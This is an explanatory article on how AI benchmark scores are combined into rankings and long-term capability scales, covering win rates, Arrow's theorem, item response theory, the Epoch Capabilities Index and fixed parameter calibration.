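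All these methods use only the order of the models on each task, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 40. Dehghani and colleagues describe a variant that groups accuracies into bands one point wide and gives every model in a band the same rank. A win rate also means little by itself, because it depends on the other models in the table. HELM's developers acknowledged this from the start. Stanford CRFM reports mean scores on the Arabic leaderboard it released in December 2025.

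Missing scores are a problem for every formula. Suppose model X scores 80, 70 and 30 on three tasks, while model Y scores 78 and 68 on the first two but has no score on the third, which is the hardest. Averaging the available scores gives X 60 and Y 73, although X did better on both shared tasks. Counting the missing score as zero gives Y 48.7, which treats a task Y was never tested on as one it failed. Win rates have a similar weakness, since a model looks better if testers ran it only on tasks where its opponents were weak.

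When some models lack scores on some tasks, maintainers can compare the models only on the tasks they share or estimate the missing scores, for example with item response theory. Zhang and Hardt estimated missing scores from the results of similar models, and they warn that this may have made some of their measurements inaccurate.

### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

Suppose a suite has five tasks, which rank three models as follows:

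| Number of tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A beats B on three of the five tasks and beats C on the same three, so A's win rate is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. B beats A on only two tasks but beats C on all five, so B's win rate is (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7. B comes first only because it beats C more often than A does. If the maintainers remove C, A leads B by 0.6 to 0.4, even though no score of A or B has changed.

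In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can avoid every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt adapt the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no method that uses only the rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

- No single task determines the final order regardless of the others.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
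- The final order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- The method produces a ranking for every possible combination of task results.

The mean win rate fails the independence condition. In the example, adding C changes the final order of A and B even though their order on each task stays the same. The theorem does not cover plain averages because they use the sizes of the scores. Adding C cannot change which of A and B has the higher average. Maintainers who choose averages avoid these reversals but have to defend the assumption that a point is worth the same on every task.

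Arrow's theorem does not show how often reversals happen in practice. Gordienko and colleagues looked for them in HELM's MMLU results, ranking models by their average rank on accuracy, response time and answer length. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models, ahead of GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Opus to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of these two, only Opus lost a place on speed. Reversals of this kind occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

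Maintainers can check whether the order of two models in their suite depends on which others are included by removing each model in turn and recalculating the ranking. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), which addresses the same problem in tests of optimisation algorithms, defines it as a comparison of A and B that gives a different result on the full table than on a subset containing both.

### Counting majorities between pairs

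Maintainers can prevent C from affecting the order of A and B by comparing models two at a time. In the five-task example, A beats B by three tasks to two, A beats C by three to two, and B beats C by five to none. A therefore ranks above B whether or not C is included.

The drawback is that majorities can run in a circle. Gordienko and colleagues found one in MMLU's formal logic questions:

| Metric | Best | Second | Third |
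|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Answer length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. These results form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three. A search through combinations of three metrics turned up such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

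They still argue that Arrow's theorem is less discouraging than it looks, because real metrics do not produce every possible combination of rankings. With an odd number of metrics, majority voting among the metrics always gives a consistent ranking if the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric peaks at one point and gets steadily worse on either side. Model size could provide such an arrangement, with speed best for the smallest models and accuracy best for larger ones.

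In tests on 83 sets of models, majorities always gave a consistent order when all three metrics measured accuracy. When one metric measured accuracy and two measured efficiency, majorities gave a consistent order in 81% of cases. Most of these sets had only three to five models, and the helpful patterns were rarer in larger sets, so circular majorities are likely to be more common on a leaderboard with hundreds of models.

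If there is no consistent order, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for one model that beats every other. If no model does, maintainers can publish a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a platform for sharing machine learning experiments, this procedure gave a full ranking for 40, a single winner for another 21 and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19.

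### The benchmark lottery

A better formula cannot make up for an arbitrary choice of tasks. Dehghani and colleagues recalculated SuperGLUE's averages for more than 55 models on different combinations of its eight tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings. The researchers call this a benchmark lottery because a model can appear superior when the accepted tests happen to suit it.

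Many of the models were variants of one basic design, so some of these reversals probably reflect tiny differences in score. Other suites in their study give stronger evidence. On VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks in three categories, a different model ranked first in each category. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the model with the best overall score was not the best on any of the five tasks they compared separately. Leaving out one task changed the overall winner in two of four trials. They add that averaging favours models without a weak task, but some users need a model that is excellent at one thing.

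*Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even leaderboards meant to measure similar abilities often disagree. Other work looks for small sets of datasets that preserve the ranking from a larger collection, as *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) does for time series classification. This can reduce computation, but the small set inherits any bias in the larger one.

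### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

A suite that repeated one task under several names would have a very stable ranking but tell readers little. Zhang and Hardt investigated how much stability suites lose as their tasks become more varied. They measured the disagreement between tasks as

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)).

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over the n tasks and the average total. In the five-task example, the totals are 9 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C, and their average is 10. S is therefore 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and the diversity is 1 − 168/600 = 0.72. Diversity would be 0 if all the tasks ranked the models the same way and about 1 if their rankings were random.

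For suites that use averages, they tested stability by replacing part of a task's answer key with random answers. This narrows the gaps between models and should not change their order on that task, but it can change their order in the average. For example, if X scores 90% and 60% on two yes-no tests and Y scores 80% and 68%, X leads by 75 to 74. Randomizing half of the first answer key lowers the expected scores on that test to 70% for X and 65% for Y, which puts Y ahead by 66.5 to 65.

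For suites that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and added whichever weaker models disturbed their order most. These are three of the results for suites that use averages:

| Suite | Diversity | Share of model pairs that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

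The more diverse suites were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for suites that use averages and 0.61 for those that use win rates. Zhang and Hardt's plots also include artificial suites with identical or random tasks, which may strengthen these correlations.

The figures in the table are worst cases. The search could randomise 99% of a task's answer key, which almost removes the task, a change few readers would call irrelevant. But when at least half of every key stayed intact, 13% of pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still change order, and one of the 100 models could move about 45 places. Randomising a key affects an average in the same way as reducing the task's weight. The ranking could therefore change this much even if no task counted more than twice as much as another, and maintainers can rarely justify their weights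 that precisely.

Maintainers can calculate both measures for their own suite with Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a free Python package.

### The Intelligence Index: from a 3-point gap to a 12-point gap

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a prominent current ranking based on a single number. Version 5, released on 27 October 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests:

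| Category | Test | What it covers | Weight | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects that produce files | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Work in simulated business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long PDF documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
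| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work in a terminal | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual accuracy (10%) and avoiding made-up answers (5%) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

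Most of the tests produce percentages, but according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons. The best model's rating is 1812, so the company has to convert the ratings before averaging them with percentages, and the conversion affects how much the test counts toward the average.

In version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5 the gap is 12 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. ("Open-weight" models are those whose weights anyone can download, although Kimi's developer had not yet released them.) A reader might conclude that open-weight models had suddenly fallen behind, but the two gaps come from different tests. The weights that Artificial Analysis published for version 4.3 show how much changed:

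- Three tests with a combined weight of 25% left the index, and the weight of GDP.pdf fell from 10% to 5%.
- Two new tests, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, received 30%.
- Revised versions of three other tests make up another 35%.

Only 35% of the weight in version 5 therefore belongs to tests carried over from version 4.3.

The new tests account for about half of the 12-point gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and Opus 59%, which adds 3.75 index points to the gap at a weight of 15%. On FrontierCode, no open-weight model scored above 28%, while Opus scored 46%, which adds at least 2.7 points. Kimi could lose ground in the index only because the company began to count tasks on which Kimi was already weak.

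A single model's score also changed between versions. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 53 when version 4.3 came out and 57 in version 5. In April 2026, under a still earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave the leading model, GPT-5.5, a score of 60. A chart of the leaders' scores from April and October would show a fall from 60 to 58, and a reader might think the best models had become worse.

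The company would have to publish scores for the same models under both versions to separate a change in the models from a change in the index. The announcement of version 5 gives the old 3-point gap but not the two scores used to calculate it.

### When to publish a profile of scores

A single number is useful when the tasks rank models in largely the same order, the units are comparable and every model has a score on every task. For example, developers can use one to compare hundreds of partly trained models, and a company can use one whose weights reflect how the company will use the model. In other cases, a profile, which lists each model's scores by task or category without a total, is usually safer.

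Opus 5.5 tops the Intelligence Index with 58 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57, but a research laboratory could reasonably choose Astra, which leads on both science tests with a weighted average of 66.6 to Opus's 59.8. Astra's physics score comes from its high effort setting, not its maximum. Moving the 10% weight of HLE-Diamond to the physics test would lower Opus by 0.7 points and raise Astra by 0.8, a combined change larger than the published gap between them. A single test's overall score can also hide differences. On HLE-Diamond, both models score 78% on reasoning questions, but Opus scores 58% on knowledge questions and Astra 50%.

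A single ranking can also leave a large minority of users without a suitable model near the top. Suppose 60% of users prefer models a, b and c to all others, while 40% prefer d, e and f. A ranking by overall votes could put a, b and c at the top, and a user from the smaller group who tried only those three would find nothing suitable. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) examines this problem on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, and draws on the principle that a large group with similar preferences should be fairly represented in the result.

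Maintainers should publish a profile without a total in any of these cases:

- Leaving out one task, or changing the weights moderately, changes the leader.
- The scores include qualities that users value differently, such as accuracy, speed and cost.
- Models lack results on different tasks.
- Identifiable groups of users would choose different models.

If readers or funders insist on a total, the maintainers should fix the weights before seeing the results, and publish the formula, the version and the full table. They can also report each model's range of ranks when they leave out one task at a time. A model that ranks first on the full suite but as low as fourth without one task would be listed as "first to fourth".

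## Placing models from different years on one scale

Averages and win rates work for models tested on the same benchmarks, but they are of little use for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Testers rarely run the older model on current benchmarks, and the newer one would get almost everything right on the old ones. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams, and educational testers developed item response theory (IRT) to solve it. IRT is a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on a single scale.

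### From single questions to whole benchmarks

The simplest version, the one-parameter model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A test-taker with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. The same relationship can also run backwards, from a probability P to the gap:

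ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b.

If two pupils took different exams, a tester who knows how difficult the items were can work out both pupils' abilities and compare them. In practice the tester starts out knowing neither the abilities nor the difficulties, so software estimates them together by looking for the values that best fit all the answers. This works only if some pupils took both exams or some items appeared in both.

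The two-parameter model adds a slope a, so that P = σ(a(θ − b)). With a slope of 2, a test-taker one unit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, compared with 62% for a slope of 0.5. A steep item is good at separating test-takers just above its difficulty from those just below it, but gives little information about anyone else. A three-parameter model also allows for correct guesses.

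IRT normally requires the result of every item, which few testers publish. Ho and colleagues therefore apply the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope depends on how much the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

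Using whole-benchmark scores brings in many more tests, but splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the results, even though no model's answers had changed.

### A link worked by hand

When every slope is 1, you can link two tests with a calculator. Suppose model Z took tests 1 and 2, and model Y took only test 2. Test 1 has a difficulty of 0.

1. Z scored 95% on test 1. Its ability is therefore ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94.
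2. Z scored 25.8% on test 2. Since ln(0.258 / 0.742) = −1.06, test 2 is 1.06 units above Z's ability, at a difficulty of 4.0.
3. Y scored 20% on test 2. Since ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39, Y's ability is 4.0 − 1.39 = 2.61.

Y never took test 1, but the formula predicts that it would have scored about 93%.

If Z had scored 97% on test 1 instead of 95%, its ability would be 3.48, the difficulty of test 2 would be 4.53, and Y's ability would be 3.15. Y's estimate would rise by 0.53 units, although Y's score would be the same. If Z's score on test 1 had instead risen from 50% to 52%, Y's estimate would have risen by only 0.08.

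The curve is almost flat near its ceiling, so models with very different abilities get nearly the same score. A small error in a score s changes the estimated ability by roughly

error in ability = error in score / (s(1 − s)).

An error of one percentage point in a model's score shifts its estimated ability by 0.04 units at a score of 50%, 0.21 units at 95%, and a full unit at 99%. Chance alone can cause errors of this size. On a test with 198 questions, the standard error of the estimated ability is 0.14 for a model that scores 50% and 0.33 for one that scores 95%.

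Mistakes in the answer key can cause larger errors. If 3% of the answers in test 1's key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97%, and Z's 95% would be almost perfect. Correcting for this would raise Y's ability from 2.61 to 3.53. A tester can reduce chance errors by linking the tests through many models instead of one, but a faulty key affects all the models' scores in the same direction.

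Scores near 0% cause the same problem as scores near 100%. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

### The Rosetta Stone fit

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to the mostly empty score table described earlier. Epoch AI had run some of the benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath (a set of difficult mathematics problems), under consistent conditions. The other scores came from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models. If a model had several scores on a benchmark, Ho and colleagues kept the highest.

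The software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to make the sum of squared errors,

Σ (actual score − σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)))²,

as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values. This usually takes a few seconds.

The scores alone cannot determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Suppose a model has a capability of 3 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. The predicted score is σ(2), or 88%. Adding 10 to both the capability and the difficulty leaves the gap at 2 and the prediction at 88%. Halving the original capability and difficulty and doubling the slope also gives 88%, since 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) is 2. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero point and the unit by giving the pronoun test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This choice does not affect which models are rated more capable than others.

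These are some of the resulting capabilities:

| Model | Capability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1, high effort | 2.28 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 2.65 |

The fit did not use release dates, but the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Y's ability changed by about the same amount in the worked example, so a two-point difference in one near-ceiling score can look like a year of progress.

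A capability of 2.65 means little by itself. To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task takes people if a model can complete it at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The fit had an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Some correlation was likely because newer models tend to do better on almost any measure. That is also true of individual benchmarks, yet the median R² for the 18 that could be compared was only 0.62. Six of them beat the combined scale on the held-out models, though none of the six had more than 13 models. According to the formula, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, which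 means it doubles about every four months, although the paper's main text gives five.

The residuals, or differences between actual and predicted scores, suggest that some models are specialised. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images and other media.

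They also looked for a change in the speed of progress and found one in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. However, the same method falsely detected an acceleration an average of 38% of the time in artificial data that had none.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind funded the original paper, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product. The index began with nearly 40 benchmarks and now has 59, and Epoch has published scores for 264 models. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as MMLU, SuperGLUE and WinoGrande.

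Before fitting, Epoch rescales the scores to allow for guessing and known errors. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers. If this limited the highest achievable score to 57%, a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. Epoch also takes each model's best result across effort settings and service providers, so the index estimates its best performance.

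The method has changed since the paper. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit that estimates how noisy each benchmark is and produces a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best value. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for all other models. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores are between 10% and 90%, which excludes models whose position would depend entirely on the flat ends of the curve.

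Benchmarks with the same difficulty can be useful over very different ranges. WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

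ARC-AGI separates models near 145 more sharply than WeirdML but stops being informative sooner, which affects comparisons between the current leaders. Epoch AI reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. Six days later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. By the formula, the gap between 169 and 174 corresponds to about four percentage points on WeirdML but only half a percentage point on ARC-AGI.

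According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The first of those reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 137. If the best score had risen steadily from there by 14 points a year, it would have reached about 167 by November 2026, so the latest record is ahead of that trend.

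The uncertainty in a single model's score is large relative to a year's progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that interval spans about six months of progress. Epoch advises particular caution with estimates for models from before 2023.

Old scores can also change. Epoch fits all the data together, so new results can shift the score of a model that nobody has retested. A quoted ECI score therefore needs a date, and a chart of progress should take all its scores from the same fit. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* presents an alternative called ADeLe, which labels each question with the level of each ability it demands. A model's scores then do not depend on which other models are in the data, but somebody has to label every question.

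### Artificial Analysis' Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched a long-term scale, the Progress Index, on 27 October 2026, together with version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The Intelligence Index changes its tests too often to show long-term trends. It dropped MMLU-Pro in January 2026, GPQA Diamond in September and the original Humanity's Last Exam in October.

For its Progress Index, Artificial Analysis uses item response theory (IRT) to estimate a single general capability from its own evaluations. *AI Trends* shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. It also uses levels on the scale as thresholds, for example to chart how the price of reaching a given capability changes over time.

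Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so its data should contain fewer differences in procedure than a collection of published scores. But its procedures also change. It limited agents to 100 rounds and a million input tokens per attempt on Terminal-Bench Hard, then allowed 250 rounds with no token limit on the replacement, Terminal-Bench 2.1. In August 2026 it also replaced the language models that grade three of its tests.

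If a tester treats results from before and after such a change as one benchmark, the fit will attribute the effect of the new procedure to the models. The tester can avoid this by entering the two versions as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty, as Epoch does with the old and new versions of FrontierMath. The versions then need enough models in common to connect them. Readers can't directly compare Progress Index scores with ECI scores, because the two organisations use different data and scales.

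### One ability or several?

Both indexes reduce a model to one number, which is reasonable only if models that are better at one kind of task are usually better at others. The Rosetta Stone results give this assumption some support. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. But Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of essentially the same data that found a second pattern, which its author called "Claudiness": strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

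*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single capability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Models have passed every group of people in the comparison on scientific knowledge, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, a contrast that a single number would hide. But the extra detail makes the estimates less stable. Four of the ten runs converged on a different solution, which shifted the expected dates for matching human performance by a few months to several years.

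Sparse data make it hard to determine how many abilities a scale needs. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted a similar one-dimensional scale to scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Further dimensions could be sought by checking whether models that score higher than predicted on one benchmark also tend to do so on certain others. Different models had taken different benchmarks, so only 9.2% of the table needed for this check could be filled in. The ten benchmarks that Zhu used to connect older and newer models mostly ranked models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.81 between pairs. The weakest reliable agreement was between GSM8K, a mathematics test, and the older tests of knowledge, possibly because they measure partly different abilities.

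Epoch offers separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index. A model might have an ECI of 155 overall but 160 for mathematics if its mathematics results are typical of a model with a general score of 160. Reporting both kinds of score is a practical compromise for a suite, because the general score can show the long-term trend and the separate scores can show buyers where a model is unusually strong or weak.

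### Uneven data and borrowed scores

A model with many scores gets a more precise position than a model with few. Zhu found that the strongest models had more precise estimates than the weakest, with a median standard error of 0.084 for the strongest fifth and 0.187 for the weakest fifth. Developers and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks, and the number of scores explained most of the difference. Zhu had expected the newest and strongest models to have the least precise estimates, because they score near the ceiling on many tests. But the formula Zhu used assumes that a score is equally informative anywhere on the scale, so it could not measure how much precision is lost near the ceiling.

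Connections between groups of models matter as much as the number of scores. Suppose one group was tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones. Adding 5 to the ability of every model in the second group and to the difficulty of every benchmark it was tested on would not change any predicted score, so the data could not show which group was better. Testing one model on benchmarks from both groups would link the two scales, but any error in that model's scores would shift every model in one group relative to the other.

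Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has a weak connection of this kind. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation, the two sets of data overlap so little that Anthropic's scores cannot be compared directly with the public ones.

Scores from outside sources also depend on the evaluation procedure. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, and without a correction for guessing, LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% would give ability estimates 0.6 units apart. That is more than the best models gained in a year on Ho and colleagues' scale. Using many benchmarks would reduce such an error only if the procedures did not consistently favour the same models.

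Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can choose which results to report, and counters this by using its own tests and independent leaderboards. Independent results are scarcest for the older benchmarks. Across the ten benchmarks that connect the early and recent parts of Zhu's scale, 40% of the scores came from the models' developers.

### Contamination, and a trend that moved while the ranking stayed put

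Contamination is especially harmful when it affects a link. Suppose model Z, which scored 95% on test 1, would have scored 88% if the test's questions had not been in its training data. Its true ability would then be 1.99 instead of 2.94. The difficulty of test 2 would fall to 3.05, and Y's ability would fall from 2.61 to 1.66. Contamination of an old test can therefore make a newer test look harder than it is, and make every model that took only the newer test look more capable than it is.

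Zhu tried to detect contamination in the ten linking benchmarks. The most direct method is to compare models released before a benchmark was published, which could not have trained on it, with models released afterwards. This was impossible for seven of the benchmarks because they were older than nearly every model in the data. Zhu therefore checked whether models from particular years did better or worse on a benchmark than their overall ability would predict. This check was possible for nine benchmarks and flagged six. Contamination could explain these results, but so could other differences between models from different years.

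Zhu needed the scale to measure how fast the price of AI services was falling after allowing for improvements in quality. The calculation estimates

log price = constant + gradient × ability + effect of the month.

The gradient measures how much a model's price rises with its ability, and the monthly effects measure how the price of a fixed level of ability changes over time. In the first version of the study, this price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%.

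Zhu then removed the six flagged benchmarks and repeated the analysis. The ranking of 496 models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the new and old rankings. But the estimated fall in price shrank from 0.73 log points a year to 0.24, or about 21% a year.

A ranking can stay the same after such a change because it doesn't depend on the distances between models. If three models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on one scale and 1, 1.2 and 3 on another, their order is identical, but the improvement from the first model to the second is 80% smaller on the second scale. In Zhu's case, the altered distances roughly halved the gradient. If posted prices stay the same while the models on sale improve by one unit, the quality-adjusted price falls by 1 log point with a gradient of 1, but by half as much with a gradient of 0.5.

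The exact size of the effect is less certain than the first version suggested. Zhu later found that a change of data source had caused the apparent price fall in the final month. Without that month, the main estimate of the yearly decline was 0.51 log points instead of 0.73. The revision also gives three main estimates of how much the decline slows without the flagged benchmarks, depending on how the calculation handles uncertainty in the abilities:

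| Treatment of uncertainty | Slowdown in log points a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Use the best estimate of each ability | 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.74 |
| Correct the gradient for measurement error | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| Draw many plausible values for each ability (chosen in advance) | 0.17 | −0.32 to 0.67 |

The last interval includes zero, so under the method Zhu chose in advance, the data do not establish that the decline slowed. The case against relying on rankings still holds, because readers cannot determine from a correlation of 0.998 which of these results is right.

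The same problem applies to claims about the speed of AI progress. Epoch treats the ECI as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability* objects that the assumptions of the statistical model determine the size of these intervals, as they do for IQ scores. Epoch's finding that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024 depends on those intervals. METR's time horizons also show an acceleration, but a smaller one of 40%, in October 2024. The two measures are no longer fully separate, because the time horizons are now one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks.

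Maintainers who publish a trend can test how much it depends on the links by refitting the scale without the oldest benchmarks, then without developers' scores, and then without each widely used benchmark in turn. For each fit, they should publish the yearly gain as well as the ranking. If the gain ranges from 8 to 15 points a year while the order of the models barely changes, the scale is reliable enough to rank models but not to measure how fast the field is improving.

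## Adding datasets without rerunning every model

Maintainers have to add new datasets to a long-term scale as the old ones become too easy. Suppose a suite covers 400 models and its maintainers add a dataset of 1,300 questions. Scoring every model would require 520,000 answers, some from models that their developers no longer offer. The maintainers would then have to refit the scale, which can change published results.

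Old results can change because every refit resets the scale's zero point, which is often the average test-taker's ability. If the maintainers add enough strong models to raise the average by 0.5, every old model's ability falls by the same amount, even though its answers haven't changed. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) reports a case in which a test-taker's estimate moved by 69% of the spread in scores when only the other test-takers changed.

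### Fixed parameter calibration

Educational testers prevent such shifts by keeping the estimated difficulties of some old questions, called anchor items, and fitting new questions around them. This is fixed parameter calibration. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, applied it to language models, using a version of IRT with several abilities:

P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + aₖθₖ + d).

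Here the θs are the model's abilities, the a's are weights for how much the item depends on each ability, and d is higher for easier items. Suppose a model has a knowledge ability of 1.0 and an arithmetic ability of 0.5. An arithmetic item with weights of 0.2 and 2.0 and a d of −1 gives a sum of 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% chance of a correct answer. A history item with weights of 1.5 and 0.1 and the same d gives 0.55, or 63%. In practice, the software estimates the abilities from patterns in the answers, and they may not match any named skill.

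The method has four steps:

1. Run a group of reference models on the first dataset, and estimate their abilities and the items' parameters together.
2. Group items with similar parameters into clusters, and make the most representative item in each cluster an anchor. A hundred clusters give 100 anchors.
3. When a new dataset arrives, fit its items to the reference models' answers without changing the parameters of the old anchors. Then choose anchors from the new dataset and fix their parameters too.
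4. Give a new model only the anchors. Find the abilities that make its answers most probable, and use them to predict its accuracy on the full suite.

The third step is easy to do by hand with one ability and a slope of 1. Suppose 100 reference models each have an ability of about 1, estimated from the old anchors, and 27 of them answer a new question correctly. The log-odds of a correct answer are ln(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1. They equal ability minus difficulty, so the question's difficulty is about 2 on the old scale. The old anchors' parameters have not changed, so earlier ability estimates remain valid.

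Habba and colleagues got much larger errors when they chose the items with the steepest slopes as anchors than when they chose anchors by clustering. Steep items separate models most sharply, but the steepest ones covered only a narrow range of difficulty, while clustering spread the anchors across easy and hard items.

### Results for 395 and 428 models

Habba and colleagues tested the method on 395 models with six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models with MMLU, treating its 57 subjects as separate datasets. They added the datasets one at a time and predicted each test model's accuracy on the latest one. With 100 anchors per dataset, the average error was 2 to 3 percentage points and did not build up as the suite grew. Refitting all the parameters together at every step took more computation as the suite grew but was no more accurate.

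They also compared the predicted order of the models with the order from the full tests. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical:

| Questions per dataset | Random sample | Joint refitting | Fixed calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Leaderboard, 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Leaderboard, 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMLU, 10 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
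| MMLU, 25 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| MMLU, 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
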